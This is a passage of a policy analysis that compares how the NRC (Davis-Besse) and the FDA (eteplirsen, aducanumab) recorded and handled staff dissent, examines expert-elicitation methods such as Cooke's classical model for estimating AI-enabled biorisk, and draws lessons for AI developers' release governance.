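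The professors thought the NRC should have considered corrosion, since French plants had reported it years before. The agency knew about the French experience and had concluded in a 1994 internal memorandum that leaks could corrode a lid but would need at least six to nine years to weaken it. The NRC replied that it had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the lid during earlier shutdowns, and that leaks onto a clean lid leave dry, harmless crystals. That helps explain why staff missed the hole, but it does not excuse the lack of a margin of error.

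The officials also disagreed about how to use the estimate. Some accepted the February date largely because of it. One recommended accepting the date but ignored the estimate. Another, who knew the data on cracks, had wanted the shutdown order because he thought the data were too limited to support any reassuring probability. The NRC has a formal procedure for combining expert estimates of earthquake hazards, but staff at the November meeting just took a vote.

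### What the watchdogs concluded

The NRC's internal investigator, the Inspector General, concluded that the delay came "in large part" from a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's goals included reducing unnecessary burdens on operators. The agency also had practical reasons to wait. One engineer believed that the country had only two sets of the necessary inspection equipment, and a manager wrote that it would be "punitive" to close a plant and leave it idle until a set arrived.

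Meserve, writing for all the commissioners, rejected this conclusion. He said staff had considered cost only after agreeing that safety was not at stake, and pointed to the unanimous second vote. The Inspector General's report also records that vote, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Staff probably did not knowingly accept a danger because of cost, but cost may well have encouraged them to look for a question they could all answer the same way.

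The Inspector General also found that staff had come to demand absolute proof of a fault before closing a plant, although the law required only a lack of reasonable assurance. Staff could not get such proof, because nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running. Meserve denied that the agency had any such rule. That may be true of its formal policy, but many staff told the investigators that they would not act without proof. They also had no need to fear a legal fight, because FirstEnergy's president had told the director that he would shut the reactor down voluntarily if the NRC's engineers remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough.

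The commissioners did accept part of one finding, agreeing that staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering. The NRC had thought the company would assign an operator solely to emergency cooling, but FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties. The two sides resolved the misunderstanding within weeks, but by then the NRC had already accepted the offer. There was no record of who attended the meeting on 28 November, how they voted or what they said.

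GAO concluded that it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because there was so little documentation. It recommended specific guidance on shutdowns, covering the factors to consider, the weight of each and the quality of evidence required. The NRC refused, arguing that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers should decide unusual ones after consulting experts. But unusual cases are where managers most need to know, before they hear from the company, how much doubt justifies a shutdown.

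### How NRC staff can dissent

The three people who voted for the shutdown order could have used a formal procedure. In 2001 it had two stages, a Differing Professional View and then a Differing Professional Opinion. The NRC has since merged the two and added a procedure for objecting before a decision is final. In outline, an employee who disagrees now has these options:

1. **Informal discussion.** The employee raises the matter with a supervisor or a more senior manager. Most disagreements should end here, often without any record.
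2. **Non-concurrence.** Before an official signs an important document, the staff who worked on it usually have to state their agreement, or "concur". An employee can refuse and write down why. The managers responsible must reply in writing, and both the objection and the reply go to the official who will sign.
3. **Differing professional opinion.** Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can challenge it in writing. A panel of three, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, examines the issue and reports to the head of the office or region, who issues a written decision.
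4. **Appeal.** An employee who is still dissatisfied can usually appeal to the executive director, the agency's most senior staff member.

None of these steps gives the employee a veto, because an official can answer an objection and still sign. But someone has to answer it, and a later investigator can see the objection and judge how good the answer was.

The non-concurrence procedure would have suited the three dissenters, because they disagreed before the agency had committed itself. But staff can use it only to object to a document, and at Davis-Besse the agency accepted the offer in a letter and did not write the safety analysis until a year later. Requiring managers to write down their reasons before they act is therefore as important as any right to disagree with them.

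Formal channels also help only if people dare to use them. Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* reports that in an independent survey in 2002, just 53 per cent of NRC employees thought it was "safe to speak up in the NRC". Public Citizen is an advocacy group that was campaigning against the plant's owner. The figure covers the whole agency, so it does not show that the three dissenters were afraid. But the director they would have been opposing had asked them in person whether they were comfortable, and few people would find it easy to start a formal dispute at that moment.

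### What a company could copy

An AI company could adopt non-concurrence almost unchanged. A red-teamer who thinks the example chatbot's safeguards fail too often for release could decline to concur with the safeguards report and explain why in one page. The head of the safeguards team would have to reply in a page, and the chief executive would receive both pages before deciding. This would take a few days at most, and would go further than the developers' current rules, which do not require anyone to answer a dissenting reviewer.

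The panel would need more adapting. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so a panel that takes months can still change how the NRC treats the plant. An AI model may be out of date before such a panel finishes, as Anthropic's pilot review showed. A company's panel would need a deadline of a few weeks and the power to recommend interim limits, such as switching off the disputed function. Letting the dissenter suggest one of the members would have no downside.

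A company could also decide what question it is asking, and where the burden of proof lies, before the results arrive. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 when it applied stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. The NRC's draft order used the same reasoning, but the NRC abandoned it in the second vote. If a release committee changes the question during a meeting, the minutes should record both questions and the votes on each.

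Other features of the case depend on the NRC being a public body. Its staff did not work for FirstEnergy, and the agency earned nothing from the plant's electricity, although industry fees paid for most of its budget. The Inspector General and GAO could obtain internal e-mails, briefing slides and the draft order, and they published their findings without needing the agency's approval. A company can invite outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR, but it chooses what to show them unless a law gives them the right to see more.

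The NRC's appeals process is also harder for an AI company to copy. At the NRC, even the executive director answers to five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. In an AI company, an appeal that followed the same route would end with the chief executive, who probably approved the release. The company could instead send appeals to its board, or at Anthropic to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if those bodies had their own technical advisers.

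The NRC's staff had no stake in FirstEnergy's profits, yet the Inspector General found that they had given heavy weight to the company's costs. An AI company's own release team is under even more pressure, so someone outside the team should chair the release meeting and choose the question to be voted on.

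## Eteplirsen and aducanumab: recorded dissent and conditional approval at the FDA

The three staff members who voted to shut Davis-Besse left no written objection. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), scientists sign their reviews of each new drug, and managers may not alter a review once it is final. Since 2007 the law has also required the agency, after approving a new drug, to publish a summary that notes any disagreement within the review team and how officials resolved it.

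Over strong objections from their own reviewers, senior FDA officials approved eteplirsen for a muscle disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021. Both approvals were conditional on further research.

### Approval now, proof later

For ordinary approval, a company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, typically two trials with statistically significant results. That can take many years if the disease progresses slowly or is rare. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases, and Congress wrote it into law in 2012.

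Under accelerated approval, the company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Lower blood pressure, for instance, stands in for fewer strokes. The FDA must find the drug's effect on the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must usually then run a confirmatory trial, and the agency can withdraw its approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

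The company must still prove that its drug changes the surrogate. Eric Bastings, an FDA official who reviewed eteplirsen, warned that accelerated approval "cannot be used to compensate for weak or insufficient data", as RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory specialists, reported. But no regulation defines "reasonably likely", as Unger (2016) pointed out in *Agency Scientific Dispute*.

### Eteplirsen: a trial of 12 boys

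Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 boy in 3,600. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells against strain, and usually die before 40. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, helps cells skip a faulty stretch of the gene and make a shortened form of the protein. The drug could suit about 13 per cent of patients.

Sarepta's main trial had only 12 boys. Four took a placebo for 24 weeks while eight took one of two doses, and then all 12 took the drug. The trial failed on its main measure, the distance a boy could walk in six minutes. After three and a half years, the boys' decline was indistinguishable from that of untreated patients elsewhere.

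The case for approval therefore depended on dystrophin, which Sarepta measured in several ways.

| Measurement | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle fibres containing any dystrophin, as published in 2013 | Increase to 23% of normal | Three pathologists who reread the images without knowing which boys had taken the drug found much weaker results |
| Fibres containing any dystrophin after 180 weeks | 17.4%, against 1.1% in untreated samples | Most of the untreated samples came from other boys |
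| Amount of dystrophin after 180 weeks | 0.93% of normal | This is the level found, not the increase |
| Change in the amount after 48 weeks, in a second trial | Increase of 0.22 to 0.32% of normal | The measurement was reliable, but the increase was tiny |

The fibre counts look impressive because a fibre with the faintest trace of dystrophin counts as positive. The 2013 figure was also weak because a single technician read the faint images on an old monitor in a room with a window and had to stop around midday when the light became too bright, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*.

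The last measurement is the best, because it compared samples from the same muscle in each boy and FDA staff oversaw the laboratory work. The drug added an average of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin, and only one of the 12 boys with usable results gained more than 1 per cent.

An advisory committee of outside experts and patient representatives met in April 2016, before these last results existed. It voted 7 to 3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The consumer representative and two patient representatives cast three of the six votes for accelerated approval.

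### Woodcock's reasons and Unger's objections

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway. Many experts assumed that a boy needed about 10 per cent of the normal amount of dystrophin to have a milder disease. She argued that this figure came from older methods that overstated small amounts, and said she had found no evidence of any threshold. In one study, patients whose mutation might let them make traces of dystrophin kept walking about two years longer than others. She reasoned that even six more months of walking would matter to a boy.

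She also argued that flexibility was justified because the disease was rare, killed children and had no approved treatment, and the drug seemed relatively safe. She had told the advisory committee that regulators worry about approving drugs that don't work but give little thought to rejecting drugs that do, even though that error harms patients.

Ellis Unger, who directed the office responsible for the review, agreed that eteplirsen increased dystrophin and that some patients might benefit. But he thought Woodcock had shown only that a benefit was possible. The review team unanimously opposed approval, and Unger's superior, John Jenkins, sided with him.

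Unger proposed testing higher doses. In monkeys, raising the dose from 40 to 320 milligrams per kilogram had increased the drug's effect on the gene's instructions more than tenfold, but the boys had received only 30 or 50. He suggested randomly assigning boys in the second trial to the existing dose or a much higher one. Meanwhile, other patients could get the drug through an expanded access programme, with the company recovering only its costs.

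Unger had the better argument on the evidence. The walking study suggests that traces of dystrophin might help, but a test of four patients detected none, so the study cannot show that an increase of 0.3 per cent is enough. Woodcock's concern about the harm of rejecting a good drug is a reason to tolerate more uncertainty, but it doesn't make eteplirsen more likely to work. Unger's plan would have reduced that harm while producing the missing evidence.

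Woodcock gave the agency's dispute board another reason for approving eteplirsen. She said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. She did not mention this reason in her written decision.

### The appeal

Under the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes, an employee who disagrees with a decision can appeal in writing to the manager above the person who made it, and then to each higher manager up to the director of the centre. Managers must answer in writing. In serious cases, a temporary panel can advise the director, and the dissenter can usually nominate candidates for one of its seats. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the Commissioner's office, where a review board checks whether the centre heard the employee and considered the relevant evidence.

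Under the procedure, the director judges the dispute, but in this case the director, Woodcock, was a party to it. She and Unger agreed to skip the panel, which might have taken another 50 working days and which Unger thought would not change her mind. Unger appealed to the Commissioner in July 2016.

Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the board and reported its findings in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). The board interviewed Unger, Woodcock, the drug centre's ombudsman and a reviewer who asked to remain anonymous. It concluded that Unger had an adequate opportunity to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It did not recommend sending the decision back to her.

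But the board was troubled by how Woodcock had run the review. She had leaned towards approval since 2014, and on 4 May 2016 she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, before they had finished even their draft reviews. When she circulated her reasoning in July, most of them saw no point in challenging it. The anonymous reviewer knew the cited studies well but offered no comments, believing Woodcock had already decided. The procedure protected Unger, who was senior and persistent, but did not draw out criticism from the rest of the team.

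The board also noticed that no independent party had ruled on Unger's scientific argument. It urged the Commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

Califf deferred to Woodcock in September. He said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved, and that the file contained adequate evidence to support her conclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. He later explained he didn't think "a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", quoted in BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

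This is a good reason for a Commissioner not to decide the science himself, but it does not explain why Califf passed over the board's other suggestion, a panel. A panel could have given Unger an independent answer without involving a politician. BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug* reported that two days before Califf's decision, Unger had asked him to let the regulatory record show that there was "no scientific basis" for the finding of "reasonably likely".

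### Ten years without confirmation

The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016, and Retraction Watch put its price at around $300,000 a year. The condition on the approval was weak. BioPharma Dive (2025) pointed out that the agency required a study of whether higher doses worked better, but not of whether the drug slowed the disease overall. In mid-2026 Sarepta still listed eteplirsen as having accelerated approval.

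Califf had written that the "serious shortcomings" in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent, Lincoln Daily News reported. In 2019 FDA staff rejected golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug whose application relied on the same surrogate endpoint. Sarepta appealed and won, although the official who granted the appeal criticised the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. The agency approved a third such drug, casimersen, in 2021.

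In 2025 Sarepta reported the results of the confirmatory trial of golodirsen and casimersen. After 96 weeks, treated patients climbed a short staircase an average of 0.05 steps a second faster than the others. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* reported a p-value of 0.309, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 31 per cent of the time if the drugs did nothing. Sarepta applied for full approval anyway, and the FDA agreed to review the applications. The drugs could still be withdrawn if the FDA refused, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*.

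The failed trial weakens the argument that a small rise in dystrophin is likely to help, but it does not prove that eteplirsen is useless, since it tested different drugs in patients with different mutations. Sarepta's four Duchenne therapies, including a gene therapy, had nearly $2 billion in sales in 2024, so the company has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales.

### Aducanumab: two trials with opposite results

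Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials with about 3,300 patients in total. The company stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Seven months later, after analysing more data, Biogen announced that one trial had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

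FDA reviewers disagreed about how to interpret aducanumab's two trials, one successful and one failed. The clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive and thought they could explain the failed one. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, thought the failed trial contradicted the successful one and that Biogen needed to run another. He presented his objections to the advisory committee in November 2020, so its members heard both sides before they voted. Ten of the 11 voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

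At the meeting, an FDA official told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, though the committee had never voted on whether reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. As at Davis-Besse, officials failed to win agreement on one question and then approved the request based on their answer to a different question.

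Three members of the advisory committee resigned over the approval of aducanumab. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent US history. The head of the FDA's biostatistics office had also opposed accelerated approval, according to minutes the agency later published.

The approval had some basis, because aducanumab clearly removed amyloid. In a later trial, lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline. But officials did not have that result in 2021, and earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. Aducanumab also carried a serious risk. Scans showed swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about 40 per cent of high-dose patients, compared with 10 per cent of those on placebo.

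After an 18-month investigation, the staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that aducanumab's approval process was "rife with irregularities". The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after a three-week review. Agency staff and Biogen had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive e-mail exchanges in a single year, and the agency had not kept proper records of many of them. The agency and Biogen had also prepared a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, with Massie's objections left to a separate review.

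The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. The drug sold poorly, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments. Patients had taken a risk on the promise that the trial would show whether the drug worked, and it will now never do so.

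### How late the trials finish

Many companies complete their confirmatory trials, but often late. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete trials. About a third of these were past their original completion dates.

The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to regular approval even when completed trials have not shown that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, all granted more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. The agency can accept other measures, such as slower tumour growth, so the conversions without evidence of these benefits were not necessarily mistakes. But patients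 may reasonably have expected confirmation to mean that the drug had such benefits.

Withdrawal can also be slow when a company resists. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, found no benefit. The FDA did not remove it from the market until 2023.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and must specify conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company has to report its progress about every six months, and the agency can withdraw an approval through a quicker procedure. The power to require an early start is the most useful change, because a company has less reason to run a trial once its drug is on the market and a bad result could hurt sales. Patients are also less willing to risk a placebo once they can get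 the drug from their doctor.

AI developers have the same incentive when they release a model on condition that they finish testing its safeguards later. A developer that has not started the tests by launch could lose customers if the results are bad.

### What AI developers do with dissent

Unger had a right to put his objection in the file and appeal to the head of the agency, and the public could read what he wrote. The published safety policies of the three leading developers give their staff much more limited means of dissent.

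| | Must someone write the dissent down? | Must someone answer it? | Does it go to the board? | Must the company publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Yes, in signed reviews | Yes, if the employee files a formal dispute | It can reach the Commissioner on appeal | Yes, at least in summary, after approval of a new drug |
| Anthropic | It collects internal feedback, with no specific rule for dissent | No | Yes, along with the other feedback on a risk report | No, unless it comes from an outside reviewer |
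| OpenAI | It records the advisory group's decision and reasoning, with no specific rule for dissent | No | Not automatically | No |
| Google DeepMind | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule | No published rule |

Anthropic comes closest. It published its internal team's review in the 2025 sabotage pilot, which shows that a company can publish such a review without much harm, but its policy does not require it to do so again.

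OpenAI, like Anthropic, lets employees report breaches of its safety policy, and it promises to track and investigate these reports. These channels are poorly suited to disagreements over judgment, because a red-teamer who thinks the example chatbot's safeguards are too weak may not believe that anyone has broken a rule. Unger's main complaint was likewise that Woodcock had drawn the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

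### What SB 53 gives employees

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

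Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

This is the closest thing in the law to the FDA's appeal, because it gets an employee's warning to the board. But the threshold is high, because the warning has to be about a specific danger. The red-teamer could use the channel if the tests suggested that novices could easily get help with a weapon. A complaint only that the company had tested too little to know might not qualify. Staff at Davis-Besse were in that position, because they could not show that the nozzles were about to fail.

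The law does not require a company to settle the technical disagreement or publish it, and these provisions do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. A company could comply with the law and still release a model without telling the public that its own safety staff had objected.

### Did publishing dissent help?

Reviewers' objections did not change either approval, but they did improve the evidence on eteplirsen. Unger, Jenkins and others urged Woodcock to wait for the second trial, which produced the only reliable measurement of how much dystrophin the drug added. This happened inside the agency, months before the public saw their reviews.

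Publication had more effect on people outside the FDA. Doctors and insurers deciding whether to prescribe or cover aducanumab could read Massie's analysis as well as the agency's announcement, and some large hospitals refused to give the drug. The House investigators could also compare what officials had said at different times, whereas GAO had far less evidence to examine in the Davis-Besse case.

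The eteplirsen papers did not stop the FDA from approving aducanumab over its statisticians' objections five years later. Unger had warned that the agency might approve other drugs on little more than the opinion of the centre's director, according to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*. But two famous disputes are a poor sample of the effects of recorded dissent. If a manager drops a bad idea because a reviewer's objection would look convincing in public, there is no scandal to study.

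Publishing objections may also discourage reviewers from speaking frankly. The reviewer who spoke to the dispute board wanted anonymity, and the board heard that at least two members of the team had left or were leaving. An AI company could avoid some of this by publishing the objection and the reply without the employee's name. It could also remove details that would help an attacker.

For an AI model, the objection would have to appear on the day of release. The FDA can publish its reviews weeks after an approval because a drug usually stays on the market for years. Many AI models last only months, and customers start using them within hours.

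## Expert panels on biological risk: measuring and combining disagreement

Unger and Woodcock could argue for months over whether eteplirsen was "reasonably likely" to help, partly because neither had to say how likely. When experts state their opinions as numbers, other people can see how much they disagree, test the opinions and combine them. Six of the seven inputs to the uplift model in the misuse safety case are numerical expert estimates.

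### The 2025 study

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, was the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons when it appeared. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

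The institute asked experts for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability, and in others in which governments and companies had taken precautions. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Scenario | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
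| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. In the last two rows, precautions cut the added risk by almost 90 per cent, from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. But one of those precautions is a law on companies that sell DNA, so an AI developer can't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction.

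The second and third rows also seem inconsistent. An AI that actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus sounds more dangerous than one that did well on a test, yet the median risk is slightly lower. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to treat these figures as precise.

### Wrong in both directions

Most of the panel thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. The condition for the experts' 1.5 per cent estimate had therefore been met.

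The institute's next survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

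| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard it is for beginners to do, but the result could also be due to chance, since there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial was also small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. Its results are weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

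Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) or less and a quarter answered 1 per cent (1 in 100) or more. A regulator would treat those two levels of risk quite differently.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The range of answers also narrowed considerably, which the institute took as a sign of growing consensus. But some respondents may have moved towards the others' forecasts without learning anything about the risk.

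The two surveys' estimates are hard to reconcile. The first panel expected a risk of 1.5 per cent once AI matched the virologists. The second panel answered after AI had done so and still gave 0.3 per cent, for a slightly broader class of disaster. The panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that a company should not treat a panel's conditional forecast as the current risk once the condition is met. The institute told TIME that it planned to put its questions to the original experts again, which would be a much better test.

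### Finding the disagreement

Experts' overall risk estimates don't show why they disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, split the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group into six parts, including how many people have the means, how many would try and how many would die. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his figures and gave their own low, middle and high estimates. They thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the true value was below their low estimate and a 5 per cent chance that it was above their high estimate.

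In several cases, two people's ranges did not overlap, so each thought the other's range very unlikely to contain the truth. But the breakdown showed where they differed. The median superforecaster's upper estimate of how many science graduates would attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's, but the superforecasters thought fewer people without such training had the means than Righetti did. Evidence about attackers' intentions would help settle the first question but not the second.

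The uncertainty also grew as the estimates moved further from things people can count. The median reviewer's range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the yearly chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

Anyone combining experts' estimates has to choose a kind of average, and the choice can decide the outcome. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent. The ordinary mean is 1.3 per cent, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is 0.2 per cent. A company with a limit of 0.5 per cent would pass using the median or geometric mean but fail using the ordinary mean, so it should choose the average before it sees the estimates.

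### Cooke's classical model

All three averages give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they know the limits of their knowledge. In his "classical model", the organisers mix the real questions with test questions to which only they know the answers.

The expert panel in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) had unusually good test questions. The facilitator tested the experts on past changes in food prices before combining their forecasts of prices after Brexit. The experts answered in confidence and saw each other's estimates and weights without names.

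For each test question, an expert gives three numbers. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the first, a 50 per cent chance for the second and a 95 per cent chance for the third. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect the four intervals to contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers.

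The organisers count how many answers actually fell in each interval and divide by the number of questions, N, to get the shares s. They measure the gap between s and p as

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for testing whether counts differ from expectations by more than chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

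For an expert whose answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1, the two sets of shares are identical, so I = 0 and C = 1. For one whose answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, each share is 0.25:

I = 0.5 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25 / 0.45) = 0.511

2N × I = 40 × 0.511 = 20.4, which gives C ≈ 0.00014

This expert was overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have held nine-tenths of them.

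| True answers in the four intervals | Calibration |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 |

The third expert in the table was too cautious and gave ranges so wide that they always contained the truth. The calibration score penalizes this only mildly, and an expert could still be well calibrated but useless. For example, someone who knew only the usual range of food price changes could give the same vague answer to every question and score fairly well. The model therefore also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

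For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10 per cent at each end. If r is the share of this interval that each of an expert's four ranges covers, the information score is

K = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

If the interval for every question runs from 0 to 100, an expert who always answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who always answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

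Each expert's weight is proportional to C × K, except that experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) explains. They then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

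If the cautious expert with K = 0.55 has perfect calibration and the confident one with K = 1.76 has a calibration of 0.10, the cautious expert gets about 75 per cent of the weight and the confident one about 25 per cent. If the confident expert's calibration is 0.00014, the cautious one gets more than 99.9 per cent. The method's main attraction is that experts can't make up for bad calibration by sounding sure. Its main danger is that one or two people can end up determining the whole panel's result because of how they answered 20 questions.

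### Do performance weights work?

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

Researchers disagree more about whether the weights improve the combined answer. Cooke and his colleague Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights and with reliance on the single best expert, and performance weights generally did best. But they judged all three approaches using the same questions and the same score that they had used to set the performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that this may have automatically favoured Cooke's method.

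Colson and Cooke answered part of this objection in 2017 with data from 33 studies. They set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's test questions and judged them on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 studies, but Colson and Cooke kept the combined score, and performance weights did better on it because they gave narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions. A narrower range may be worth a little lost calibration when forecasting food prices, but I would take the wider range for a catastrophe.

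*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, 2020) repeats earlier critics' point that equal weights also avoid the uncertainty of estimating weights. More test questions reduce that uncertainty, but experts have limited patience. The calibration formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If five of them depend on the same fact, an expert who has that fact wrong gets five bad marks for one mistake, which affects the weights.

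A sensible panel would calculate the risk using both equal and performance weights. If both results fall on the same side of the limit, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, the decision depends on a few experts' test results, and the person making it should know that.

### Letting experts talk

Experts may also disagree because one has read something the others haven't, and no weighting of their estimates can fix that. They need to talk, but in an ordinary meeting people tend to go along with whoever is senior or confident, as may have happened at Davis-Besse.

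Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the Delphi method during the Cold War to let experts share information without pressuring one another to agree. Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. They may still move towards the middle answer just because it is in the middle, as some of the institute's respondents may have done.

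The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range.
2. The group sees the anonymous answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks what could explain the highest and lowest.
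3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
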